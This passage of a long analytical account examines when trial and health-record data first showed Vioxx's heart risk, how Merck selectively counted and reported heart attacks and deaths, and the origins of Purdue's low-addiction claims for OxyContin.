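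Four days after Scolnick's email, Alise Reicin sent him a summary of a 1993 study of flurbiprofen, the only study she could find on whether an older painkiller protects the heart. Merck's scientists had expected some protection from older painkillers when they planned their trials in 1996, so they had not invented the idea to fit the result. But the explanation required naproxen to prevent four out of five heart attacks, and Merck had no trial showing that it prevented any.

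After seeing the VIGOR data, Scolnick also discussed patenting a version of Vioxx with an added ingredient to stop platelets clumping. This is limited evidence against Merck, because such a pill would make sense whether Vioxx caused clots or merely lacked a protective effect that naproxen had.

On 31 January 2001, Scolnick emailed Raymond Gilmartin, the chief executive, and David Anstice, who ran the company's business in the Americas. He wrote that there was no way to prove that naproxen's benefit explained "ALL the difference", and added: "IT IS IMPOSSIBLE TO PROVE THIS". He was right, since VIGOR gave a single ratio that depended on the unknown effects of both drugs, and no analysis of its data could show how much each had contributed. Scolnick did not say that the naproxen explanation was false, but he did say that the FDA would never fully dismiss the alternative, that Vioxx raised the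 risk.

Eight days later, Reicin told the FDA's advisers that Vioxx carried a cardiovascular risk similar to that of placebo and of painkillers that do not suppress platelets. The placebo data then available were consistent with that statement but could not rule out substantial harm. In November 2002 she was still writing to a colleague about Scolnick's interest in finding out whether naproxen "is in fact a cardioprotective agent".

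In a deposition that jurors watched in 2005, Scolnick described his concerns about Vioxx's safety but also his anger at the FDA for pressing Merck to add warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005).

Briggs Morrison, a Merck employee who had argued in 1997 for allowing aspirin in the trial, wrote in August 2001 that the company was combining data from several populations "to support a preconceived hypothesis" when the data could at best suggest hypotheses for testing. He called the exercise "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data". He was describing something close to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants.

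### Two readings in 2001

Mukherjee and colleagues published their paper in the same month as Morrison's message. They wrote that VIGOR's results could reflect harm from Vioxx, protection from naproxen, "or conceivably both". Their comparison with the aspirin trials was weak evidence, and they presented it as a reason for caution. They called for a trial designed to measure the cardiovascular effects of COX-2 drugs, and urged doctors to be careful until then with patients at risk of heart disease.

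Later that year seven scientists, five of whom worked for Merck, published a pooled analysis of the Vioxx trials in *Circulation*, a leading cardiology journal. According to Berman, they reported "no evidence for an excess of CV events for rofecoxib" and attributed the difference between the two drugs to naproxen's effect on platelets. Scolnick had told his superiors that they could not prove this interpretation.

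Merck's choice of outcome made harm harder to detect. Its pooled analyses combined heart attacks with strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes, including strokes and deaths caused by bleeding, which a drug that promotes clotting should not increase. Merck had respectable reasons for this choice, since researchers had long used the combined outcome to study aspirin and doctors seldom misdiagnose such serious events. But if a drug mainly causes heart attacks, adding strokes makes it look safer. In the trials the Berne team later pooled, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks, 1.02 for strokes and 1.55 for the combined outcome.

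### When the answer became clear

To find out when the trials had first shown an increased risk, the Berne team combined 18 trials in people with arthritis or back pain, adding the results in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

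That conclusion goes further than their data. VIGOR alone raised the number of heart attacks in the analysis from 16 to 40, so the pooled result largely repeats VIGOR's comparison with naproxen, and it can't show which drug was responsible. Divided by comparator, the estimates look like this:

| Vioxx compared with | Relative risk of a heart attack | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
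| Painkillers other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |

Merck's explanation predicts this pattern, and the placebo figure is the best evidence for that explanation. Dividing the placebo figure by the naproxen figure gives a rough relative risk of 0.35 for naproxen itself. But the approximate interval runs from 0.1 to 1.4, so naproxen might have prevented nine heart attacks in ten or caused some. The Berne team correctly noted that chance could easily explain the differences between the three rows, though with so few heart attacks their test would probably have missed a real difference.

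A later analysis avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo comparisons. It used individual patient data from all 30 placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx that Merck had conducted before the withdrawal, with 20,152 participants, and counted clotting events and deaths from any cause. By December 2000, the relative risk of these outcomes on Vioxx compared with placebo was 2.18, but the confidence interval, 0.93 to 5.81, included 1, which means no effect. By June 2001, the relative risk was 1.35 and the lower end of the interval was 1. By April 2002, it was 1.39, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.80.

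These dates are slightly less certain than they appear, because testing accumulating data repeatedly makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. The borderline finding in June 2001 is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. However, the estimates hardly changed after that date and the interval kept narrowing, as expected if the effect were real. Merck held the patient data throughout and could have run the same analysis at any point.

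Medical records might have revealed the danger without the trials. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) studied British patients who had received Vioxx. They identified 3,218 who then had a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. In a nested case-control design, they matched these patients with 10,745 other Vioxx users of the same age and sex and compared the two groups' recent use of the drug. In a case-crossover design, they compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods, which removes the effect of stable differences between patients, such as sex or genetic risk.

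The case-crossover design would have given a signal in May 2001, two years after launch, with a relative risk of 3.94 (interval 1.88 to 8.25). The case-control design would have taken three years and given a relative risk of 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). The earlier signal is less trustworthy because prescriptions for a new drug usually rise quickly, so a patient is more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not it does harm. That bias would be strongest in the first years, and the estimate for the full period was much lower, at 1.83. Both designs avoid the dispute about naproxen because they compare periods or people on Vioxx with periods or people off it.

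Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, found a still earlier signal in health records from several European countries, a relative risk of 4.5 in the third quarter of 2000. They did not correct for differences between users and non-users, and people with painful arthritis are often older and less healthy. They also estimated that researchers would have needed up to a year to get access to the records. The World Health Organization's database of spontaneous reports did not cross the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck withdrew the drug. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported there, 93 percent had happened before the withdrawal.

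The APPROVe bowel polyp trial settled the argument by comparing Vioxx at 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose, with placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports 46 clotting events on Vioxx and 26 on placebo among the trial's 2,586 patients. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) gives the risk of heart attack or stroke as 3.5 percent on Vioxx and 1.9 percent on placebo. The difference of 1.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) means one extra event for about every 62 patients treated for up to three years. The trial did not use naproxen, so Vioxx had to be the cause.

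| Data available by | Evidence | Relative risk (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2000 | European health records, uncorrected | 4.5 (2.84 to 6.72) |
| End of 2000 | Arthritis trials available by then, any comparator | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) |
| December 2000 | Trials with placebo groups | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| May 2001 | British records, case-crossover | 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25) |
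| June 2001 | Trials with placebo groups | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| April 2002 | Trials with placebo groups | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| May 2002 | British records, case-control | 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81) |
| September 2004 | Trials with placebo groups, including APPROVe | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

The outcomes differ from row to row, so the estimates' sizes are not strictly comparable. The case against Vioxx became statistically convincing on the strictest evidence, randomised comparisons with placebo, some time between mid-2001 and April 2002, more than a year after VIGOR but at least two years before the withdrawal.

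### What naproxen does to the heart

Later research gave Merck's explanation little support. The 0.86 from observational studies was probably too favourable to naproxen. The Berne team found that studies with Merck funding reported more protection than the others. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial*, which reports on a trial of naproxen in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, lists other faults in the three studies with the largest reductions in risk. One compared naproxen mainly with ibuprofen, and another counted bleeding around the brain as well as clots. In the third, people who had stopped taking naproxen long before seemed as well protected as current users, which suggests that they were healthier to start with.

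Larger analyses put naproxen close to neutral. Kearney and colleagues combined randomised trials and estimated a relative risk of vascular events of 0.92 (interval 0.67 to 1.26) for high-dose naproxen against placebo, according to *Decisions by regulatory agencies*. One set of results in *What do we know about communicating risk* put naproxen at 0.98 and Vioxx at 1.26, compared with non-use. *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs That Elevate Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2013 review, found naproxen neutral in five of six meta-analyses. These results don't exclude modest protection, but even if naproxen's relative risk were 0.67, the most favourable end of Kearney's interval, Vioxx would still have a relative risk of about 3.3 in VIGOR.

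Kearney's results also weaken Merck's comparison of Vioxx with other painkillers, mainly ibuprofen and diclofenac, which gave Vioxx a relative risk of 0.92. Compared with placebo, high-dose ibuprofen had a relative risk of 1.51 and high-dose diclofenac 1.63. If the older drugs raise the risk by about half, a relative risk of 0.92 against them implies about 1.4 against placebo, which is close to what the placebo-controlled trials eventually showed.

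Naproxen may still explain part of VIGOR's result. The fivefold difference in heart attacks in VIGOR was far larger than the increase in APPROVe, which might be due to VIGOR's higher dose, chance, or some protection from naproxen. The gap between the trials is small for clotting events as a whole, and naproxen would have needed to prevent only about a quarter of them to account for it.

### Proof of harm and reason to warn

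Topol writes in *Failing the Public Health* that each time an observational study linked Vioxx to heart attacks, Merck replied that the study was flawed and that only randomised trials could show a risk. He objected that nobody would ever learn the truth unless Merck started such a trial or the FDA asked for one.

The observational results were mixed, so Merck could find real weaknesses in them. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) lists relative risks of 1.40 in one study of heart attacks, 1.93 and 3.15 in two studies of people on high doses, and 1.0 in another study. No single study proved that Vioxx was dangerous, but by insisting on proof, Merck left patients to bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

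A warning needs less evidence than a withdrawal, because its purpose is to inform a choice between treatments. In VIGOR, a randomised trial, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. If naproxen protected the heart, a patient who switched from it to Vioxx lost that protection. Shari Targum, an FDA reviewer, wrote in February 2001 that the cardiovascular results favoured naproxen whatever the mechanism.

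The mechanism mattered for other patients. Someone choosing between Vioxx and ibuprofen, or between Vioxx and no painkiller, needed to know whether Vioxx itself caused heart attacks, and in 2000 nobody knew. Merck could have told doctors that the question was open. It would have lost sales, but doctors could have kept prescribing Vioxx to patients whose main risk was stomach bleeding. By this standard, Merck had enough reason to warn in the spring of 2000, even though it did not yet have proof that Vioxx was harmful.

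### How many people Vioxx harmed

The best-known estimate comes from David Graham, a drug safety researcher at the FDA. In 2005 he and his colleagues estimated that there had been 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. With about 20 million American users, that is 4 to 7 for every 1,000 users.

Researchers estimated these cases, rather than counting them, by multiplying how many people took the drug, and for how long, by their normal risk of heart disease and by the increase the drug causes. Each of these numbers is uncertain. An FDA report in November 2004 had linked Vioxx to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths, according to a news story that Berman cites. That figure was based on the relative risks in Graham's study of Californian patients, while the later range was based on the higher relative risks in Merck's own trials.

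The number of heart attacks a drug causes depends as much on its users' underlying risk as on how much the drug raises that risk. The Berne team calculated that a year of Vioxx would cause one heart attack for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 people like the Vioxx users in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, whose risk without the drug was eight times as high.

The length of treatment explains why some estimates are much larger. Moslemzadeh and colleagues write that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. They apparently multiplied 80 million users by APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. This assumes that everyone took Vioxx for as long as the APPROVe patients, who were to receive it for three years. Many people took it only briefly, for acute pain. The same method would give 320,000 cases in the United States, more than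 twice Graham's upper estimate. Langton and colleagues used this method to suggest several thousand extra events in Australia. The method may also understate the risk for some users, because arthritis patients are often more prone to heart disease than the people in APPROVe.

Graham's range also depends on the naproxen question, because its relative risk for high doses comes from VIGOR. Applying that figure directly assumes that naproxen did not protect the heart. If naproxen prevented some heart attacks in the trial, high-dose Vioxx caused fewer among the public than the range implies. Karha and Topol thought a total in the tens of thousands very likely, and a total of that size does not depend on the assumption about naproxen.

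## How heart attacks and deaths were counted and reported

Every estimate of the harm from Vioxx depends on which heart attacks or deaths researchers count. They decide when to stop counting, how long to follow patients who quit the treatment, and what cause to assign to each death. A company can therefore publish accurate numbers that leave a false impression. Merck was not unusual in this respect. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) found selective reporting in research on about 40 medical conditions and noted that it particularly affects data on side effects. Court documents let outsiders compare Merck's internal counts with the ones it published.

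### The VIGOR article

Merck's scientists and their academic co-authors submitted the VIGOR results to the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 May 2000, and the journal published them on 23 November. The trial had ended on 17 March, but the authors counted heart attacks only up to 10 February, while they counted stomach events for longer. After 10 February, three more patients on Vioxx had heart attacks and nobody on naproxen did, so the article included 17 of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and all 4 on naproxen.

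Three of the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, later set out the figures both ways:

| Patients | Three heart attacks | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Left out | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All | Included | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Those with no medical need for aspirin | Left out | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
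| Those with no medical need for aspirin | Included | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

On the editors' estimates of treatment time, the heart attack rate on Vioxx was about 7.3 per 1,000 patient-years before the cut-off and 7.8 after it, so the omission did not hide a late surge. The confidence intervals are so wide that relative risks of 4.25 and 5.00 are practically the same result.

The three omitted heart attacks mattered more for the question of who was at risk. About 4 percent of the patients had a medical history that would normally call for aspirin, and 8 of the heart attacks on Vioxx occurred among them. The article concluded that the risk differed between these patients and everyone else, which could reassure a doctor treating someone with a healthy heart. The editors called this conclusion misleading because all three omitted heart attacks were among the other 96 percent. The conclusion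 was unsound even without those three, since a relative risk of 2.25 in that group, with a confidence interval reaching 10, is no evidence of safety. The increase in that group was not statistically significant with or without the three events.

The inverted heart attack ratio probably misled more readers than the missing events did. As Berman points out, the article gave the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx divided by the risk on naproxen, which produced figures of 0.4 and 0.5. For heart attacks, it divided the risk on naproxen by the risk on Vioxx, which produced 0.2. Someone skimming the article would have seen only numbers below 1, which in the stomach results meant that Vioxx was safer. The inverted ratio also suited Merck's claim that naproxen prevented heart attacks.

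The VIGOR paper reported heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4 percent on Vioxx and 0.1 percent on naproxen. Counting all 20 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 17 would have raised the first figure to 0.5 percent, but the ratio of naproxen to Vioxx heart attacks would still have been 0.2, because 4/17 and 4/20 both round to that number. The paper also left out the broader count of clotting events and a graph of how those events built up over time, both of which Merck gave to the FDA.

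The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005, a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 emerged in a Vioxx lawsuit. It showed that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and at least two weeks before submitting the first of two revisions. The editors also examined a computer disk and found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before submission. Curfman said that a Merck editor had made the deletions and that they included the numbers of heart attacks and deaths, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*. On 8 December 2005, the journal published an expression of concern, a formal notice that it doubted the integrity of the data, and asked the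 authors for a correction.

Merck and the academic authors denied that the article was wrong. One author, the rheumatologist Thomas Schnitzer, defended it in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's safety monitoring board had chosen the cut-off for cardiovascular events without telling the investigators, and that researchers must not change such rules afterwards. He also said the deleted table had been empty, which contradicts Curfman's account.

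Schnitzer's argument about rules has some merit, because a fixed cut-off stops researchers from ending the count when the results suit them. But the authors could have kept the main analysis as planned and added a sentence about the three later heart attacks. Because the cut-offs differed, they also counted the events that favoured Vioxx for longer than the events that weighed against it.

Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA on 2 August 2000, more than three months before the article appeared, according to CMAJ. The agency posted its review, which included all 20 heart attacks, on 8 February 2001. In a reply to Krumholz and colleagues, Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer said the company had also presented the later events at the FDA's public advisory meeting that month. Doctors who relied on the journal did not get the full count. Schnitzer said the article's authors outside Merck learned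 of the extra events six months after publication, when the FDA's review had been online for about three months.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck ran its Alzheimer's trials to see whether Vioxx could prevent or slow the disease. Trial 078 enrolled 1,457 people over 65 with mild cognitive impairment and followed them for up to four years. Trial 091 enrolled 692 people with possible or probable Alzheimer's disease and lasted a year. Merck began a third trial, 126, but stopped it in March 2001 because Vioxx had shown no benefit in 091. Merck planned to analyse safety in these trials by intention to treat, so it tracked most patients after they stopped taking the tablets.

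This account of the deaths comes mainly from *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008). Kronmal, a biostatistician, had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck. On 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician combined the deaths in trials 078 and 091 and found 34 on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that accounts for when each death occurred, was 2.99 (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). In July 2001, Merck sent the FDA a safety report with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

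Psaty and Kronmal describe the July figures as an on-treatment analysis. But switching from intention-to-treat to on-treatment counting can only remove deaths, and the placebo total rose from 12 to 17. Their table of counting methods shows why. The relative risks below are based on the simple proportions of patients who died, with the usual approximate confidence intervals.

| Count (Vioxx against placebo) | Trial 091 | Trial 078 | Both trials | Relative risk |
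|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 v 3 | 21 v 9 | 34 v 12 | 2.9 (1.5 to 5.5) |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 v 8 | 15 v 9 | 29 v 17 | 1.7 (0.95 to 3.1) |
| On treatment or within 14 days, both trials | 9 v 2 | 15 v 9 | 24 v 11 | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.5) |

In trial 078, Merck's July report counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of its end. This removed six deaths from the Vioxx total and none from the placebo total. In trial 091, Merck instead extended the count from 14 days after the study year to three months after the trial, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo. Both changes made Vioxx look safer, and together they cut the excess of Vioxx deaths over placebo deaths from 22 to 12.

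The bottom row of the table applies the 14-day rule to both trials, using the deaths that Merck later published for trial 091, and the increase is still statistically significant. The July figures therefore looked reassuring because Merck mixed two counting rules, although Psaty and Kronmal mostly blame on-treatment counting. Merck's slides for an internal meeting in November 2001 support this explanation. With all three trials included, the relative risk of death was 2.43 on treatment and 2.56 by intention to treat, both statistically significant. Merck may have treated the trials differently because trial 091 had finished by July and trial 078 was still running, but its statistician had counted deaths consistently in April.

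The FDA noticed the excess deaths anyway. On 5 December 2001 it asked whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics committees overseeing the trials knew about the deaths, and whether they had commented on the ethics of continuing trial 078. Merck replied that the trial had no safety monitoring board, and that it had not told the ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The slides from the month before gave a P value of 0.001 for the intention-to-treat result, meaning that if Vioxx had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in a thousand trials.

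In 2002 Merck asked the participants in trial 078 to consent to an extension, and it continued the trial into 2003. During the additional follow-up, another 20 people died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck reported the intention-to-treat deaths to the FDA in 2003, without detailed analysis.

Doctors learned even less from the published articles. Merck's 2001 pooled analysis in *Circulation* drew on both trials but did not report total deaths. The 2004 article on trial 091 described all 11 deaths within the 14-day window as "non-drug related". The 2005 article on trial 078 listed deaths during and after treatment, which totaled 41 on Vioxx and 20 on placebo, but did not include a statistical test. Both articles described Vioxx as generally well tolerated. KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx* reported that Gurkirpal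 Singh, who had testified to the Senate about Vioxx, was surprised to come across the deaths on an FDA website.

Merck replied to its critics in the Swedish medical journal *Läkartidningen* that much of the difference came from causes unrelated to the drug, including car accidents, electrocutions and infections. It added that the rate of cardiovascular events during treatment in these trials was almost identical in the two groups, with a relative risk of 1.01, and that none of its other trials had shown more deaths on Vioxx. Merck had also told the FDA in July 2001 that it was still collecting data on deaths after treatment and would submit them later, which it did. In a separate press statement, Merck said it had given the agency complete mortality data. That was true by 2003, but the FDA did not have the April analysis when it asked its questions in 2001.

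The point about unrelated causes is only partly convincing. Kronmal reanalysed the complete data and found 21 deaths from heart disease on Vioxx and 6 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 3.84. Deaths from cancer were almost equal, at 12 and 11. Merck's argument about the timing of the deaths is stronger. In trial 078, 11 people in the Vioxx group and 1 in the placebo group died more than 48 weeks after stopping treatment, and it is hard to see how a painkiller could kill someone a year later. Without those deaths, the trial's totals are 30 and 19, a difference that chance could explain.

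Avorn, Sigelman and colleagues (2012) later tested Merck's claim that these trials had shown no cardiovascular danger. In *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies*, they counted deaths from clotting events in all three trials by intention to treat. Merck had criticised earlier work for relying on the diagnoses of the doctors running the trials, so they included only deaths that had gone through the company's own process for confirming such events. The relative risk of such a death was 3.57, with a confidence interval from 1.48 to 9.72. They found that the increase was already significant nearly 40 months before the withdrawal, which would be about June 2001.

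This result is compatible with Merck's figure of 1.01, because Merck counted fatal and non-fatal events together and stopped counting soon after the last dose. It isn't clear why Vioxx would raise deaths but not events as a whole. Its effects may have outlasted the treatment, or chance may have inflated a small number of deaths. An independent board with the full data could have weighed those possibilities in 2001. Psaty and Kronmal believe such a board would have stopped trial 078 early, partly because more people on Vioxx were also developing Alzheimer's disease.

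### A death in the ADVANTAGE trial

When a trial has very few heart attacks, how one death is classified can change the results. A 73-year-old woman died while taking Vioxx in ADVANTAGE, the 12-week comparison with naproxen. In 2000 a senior Merck scientist concluded that the drug had probably caused her death, according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. Alise Reicin, then a vice president for clinical research, repeatedly pressed for a different conclusion "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck told the FDA that the cause of death was unknown.

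The 2003 paper reported five heart attacks on Vioxx and one on naproxen, and correctly stated that the difference was not statistically significant. It did not mention the cardiac deaths of the woman and two other participants. If a heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group, a split at least as uneven as five to one will happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. Adding the woman's death makes the split six to one and lowers the probability to about 12 percent. If the other two had also been taking Vioxx, the split would be eight to one and the probability about 4 percent, below the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance.

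Merck's lawyer said the company had disclosed all its trial data to the FDA and that the emails showed a legitimate scientific debate about why the woman died. "Unknown" could have been a reasonable verdict, since doctors often can't establish the cause of a sudden death, but Reicin's reason for preferring it was troubling. Robert Myerburg, a cardiologist who read the emails for the *New York Times*, thought Merck appeared to be "playing around with this death". Merck had set up its outside review panels so that its own staff would not make such judgements.

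Jeffrey Lisse, the article's first author, was not in a position to catch the omission. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that, when asked about the woman's death, he said he had relied on the cardiovascular data Merck presented to him. The FDA had a report of the death that gave no cause, and the 2003 article did not mention the death. The public learned of the dispute in April 2005, after Vioxx had left the market.

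### APPROVe and the 18-month claim

Merck promptly disclosed the main result of APPROVe, the bowel polyp trial that led it to withdraw Vioxx, and said that the danger began only after 18 months of daily use. It repeated this claim in its January 2005 *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, where it wrote that the risk "did not appear to be elevated" before 18 months. The investigators made the same claim that February when they published the trial in Bresalier (2005), and reported a relative risk of 1.92 for clotting events over the whole trial.

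If the claim was right, Vioxx had not harmed anyone who took it for less than 18 months. That would have helped Merck in court, where it faced about 9,200 lawsuits by the end of 2005, according to CMAJ.

APPROVe was too small to show that the danger started late. The placebo group had 26 clotting events in three years. If 13 of them came in the first 18 months and the Vioxx group also had 13 in that time, the relative risk for that period would be 1. But the confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.1, so the data would still fit a doubling of the risk from the first day. The researchers needed evidence that the relative risk had changed during the trial, and finding no clear increase early on was not enough.

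The usual test for such a change fits an equation of the form

log(relative risk at time t) = β + γ × g(t)

and asks whether γ differs from zero. If it doesn't, the relative risk is constant. Researchers can use either time itself or its logarithm for g(t). A logarithm stretches out the early months and compresses the later ones, so the two versions can give different answers from the same events. The 2005 article described the logarithmic version, but the researchers had used the other one. On the test they had described, the change over time was not statistically significant. The journal published a correction in 2006 that withdrew the 18-month claim, as BTW Media recounts.

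The corrected APPROVe results could not establish whether the risk began immediately or later. In VIGOR, a difference between the groups had appeared sooner, but that trial used a higher dose of Vioxx and compared it with naproxen.

The counting rule made the early period even harder to interpret. At first, the researchers monitored patients for side effects only during treatment and for 14 days afterwards, according to Health Imaging's *Lancet*. Vioxx can raise blood pressure and cause fluid retention, and some patients stop taking a drug when they develop such problems. These patients left the count two weeks after their last tablet, even if they remained at higher risk of a heart attack. Those still counted were increasingly the patients who tolerated the drug well, so early and late risk were measured in different groups of people.

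The researchers later traced what had happened to the participants after they stopped treatment. Their final analysis appeared in *The Lancet* in 2008, four years after Vioxx was withdrawn, and confirmed that the drug substantially increased the risk of heart attack and stroke.

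## How Purdue's claim of low addiction risk outlasted the reports of abuse

Purdue had no unfavorable trial results to explain, as Merck did with Vioxx, because it applied to sell OxyContin without any clinical study showing that the drug was less addictive than other painkillers or harder to abuse. Its staff still made both claims to doctors from December 1995 until June 2001, more than a year after reports of abuse had reached several parts of the company. Purdue admitted this in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), which accompanied a guilty plea in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia.

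Addiction is the compulsive use of a drug despite harm. It differs from physical dependence, in which the body adapts to a drug and the person has withdrawal symptoms after stopping it. Most people who take a strong opioid every day for weeks become dependent, but only some become addicted. Many also develop tolerance and need larger doses for the same relief.

### The theory behind the label

According to the OxyContin label that the FDA approved in 1995, the slow absorption of oxycodone from the tablets "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning its tendency to attract abuse. Purdue had not tested this claim on OxyContin. The claim was based on the "rate hypothesis", the theory that drugs are more rewarding, and therefore more addictive, when they reach the brain faster.

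Purdue defended the theory in a statement to Marketplace (2017), an American radio programme. It cited a study in which an extended-release version of the tranquilliser alprazolam had less potential for abuse than the ordinary version, and a 1993 paper suggesting slow-release narcotics might be less prone to abuse. Purdue had also sold MS Contin, a slow-release morphine, for years without significant reports of abuse, and the FDA gave weight to that record.

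This was reasonable evidence about tablets swallowed whole. John Jenkins, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in 2002 that the agency had expected less abuse because the drug would enter the blood slowly "when taken properly". But people who abuse a drug often don't take it properly, and crushing an OxyContin tablet let the drug enter the blood quickly.

Purdue says that the FDA proposed the sentence. Robert Reder, the Purdue employee who discussed the label with the agency, testified that, as best he could recall, FDA staff had added it on their own initiative. Curtis Wright, an FDA official who worked on the approval and later took a job at Purdue, remembered it the same way. Marketplace raised the possibility that the sentence was connected to Purdue's market research. In February and March 1995, the company's researchers held focus groups with forty doctors and heard that the drug's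 "biggest negative" was its potential for abuse. The sentence was missing from a draft label from December 1994 but appeared in a version from August 1995. Purdue denies any connection, and the sequence alone doesn't prove one. Neither the company nor the agency had a trial to support the sentence.

The FDA's reviewers were more cautious about the drug as a whole. They found it as good as ordinary oxycodone, and one wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." The reviewers also advised that "care should be taken to limit competitive promotion". Their reviews did not bind Purdue, but some of its supervisors and employees saw them before the launch.

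### Four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients

Purdue also relied on a five-sentence letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980. Hershel Jick, a drug specialist at Boston University Medical Center, and Jane Porter had examined data on 39,946 hospital patients. They found four cases of addiction among the 11,882 who received narcotics, and concluded that addiction was "rare in medical patients with no history of addiction" (quoted in The Cullman Times, *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*).

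Four cases in 11,882 is a rate of 0.03 percent, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 9 in 10,000. The figure was quite precise, but it described hospital patients, who are given each dose by staff and are often treated for only days. A person with chronic back pain might take OxyContin at home for years. The letter did not give dosages or explain its methods, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. David Juurlink, a Toronto researcher who led an analysis of the letter's influence, told CBS News that hospital databases of the time could have missed cases, including those that emerged after patients went home.

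According to Becker in the *BMJ*, other authors cited the letter 608 times, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who receive opioids. Many left out the letter's conditions. One wrote that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". As late as 2014, researchers writing about morphine for cancer patients called the letter a "study".

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that Purdue's marketing materials relied heavily on the letter. A promotional video that Purdue mailed to thousands of doctors put the rate of addiction among pain patients at "much less than one percent", according to a lawsuit by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Jick told CBS News that he was "essentially mortified" by how others had used his letter.

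### Why the twelve-hour interval mattered

Purdue's trials showed that OxyContin taken every twelve hours was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six. The FDA's reviewers thought less frequent dosing was the only significant advantage Purdue had demonstrated. Purdue therefore had a strong commercial interest in the twelve-hour interval. Patients took ordinary oxycodone four times a day and OxyContin twice, so a patient who needed a third dose of OxyContin would lose half of that advantage.

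Similar average results in a trial do not show that every dose lasts twelve hours in every patient. If a dose wears off after eight hours, the pain returns. A patient who has become dependent may also feel restless, anxious or unable to sleep, which are early symptoms of withdrawal. The next tablet relieves both the pain and the withdrawal. A patient who goes through this twice a day learns to take the drug to relieve distress that the drug has partly caused, which is one way dependence can develop into addiction.

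A doctor can respond by prescribing the drug more often or in larger doses. Suppose that the amount in the blood falls by half every h hours once it has peaked. Raising the dose from D₁ to D₂ then prolongs relief by roughly

extra hours = h × log₂(D₂ / D₁)

If h is four hours, the dose must double to extend relief from eight hours to twelve. This also doubles the peak, which increases the risk of overdose and encourages tolerance. Adding a third daily tablet instead would increase the daily amount by only 50% and leave each dose unchanged. The calculation ignores the tablet's slow release, but it shows why a company that insists on twelve hours will tend to push patients towards stronger tablets.

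### What Purdue's sales staff told doctors

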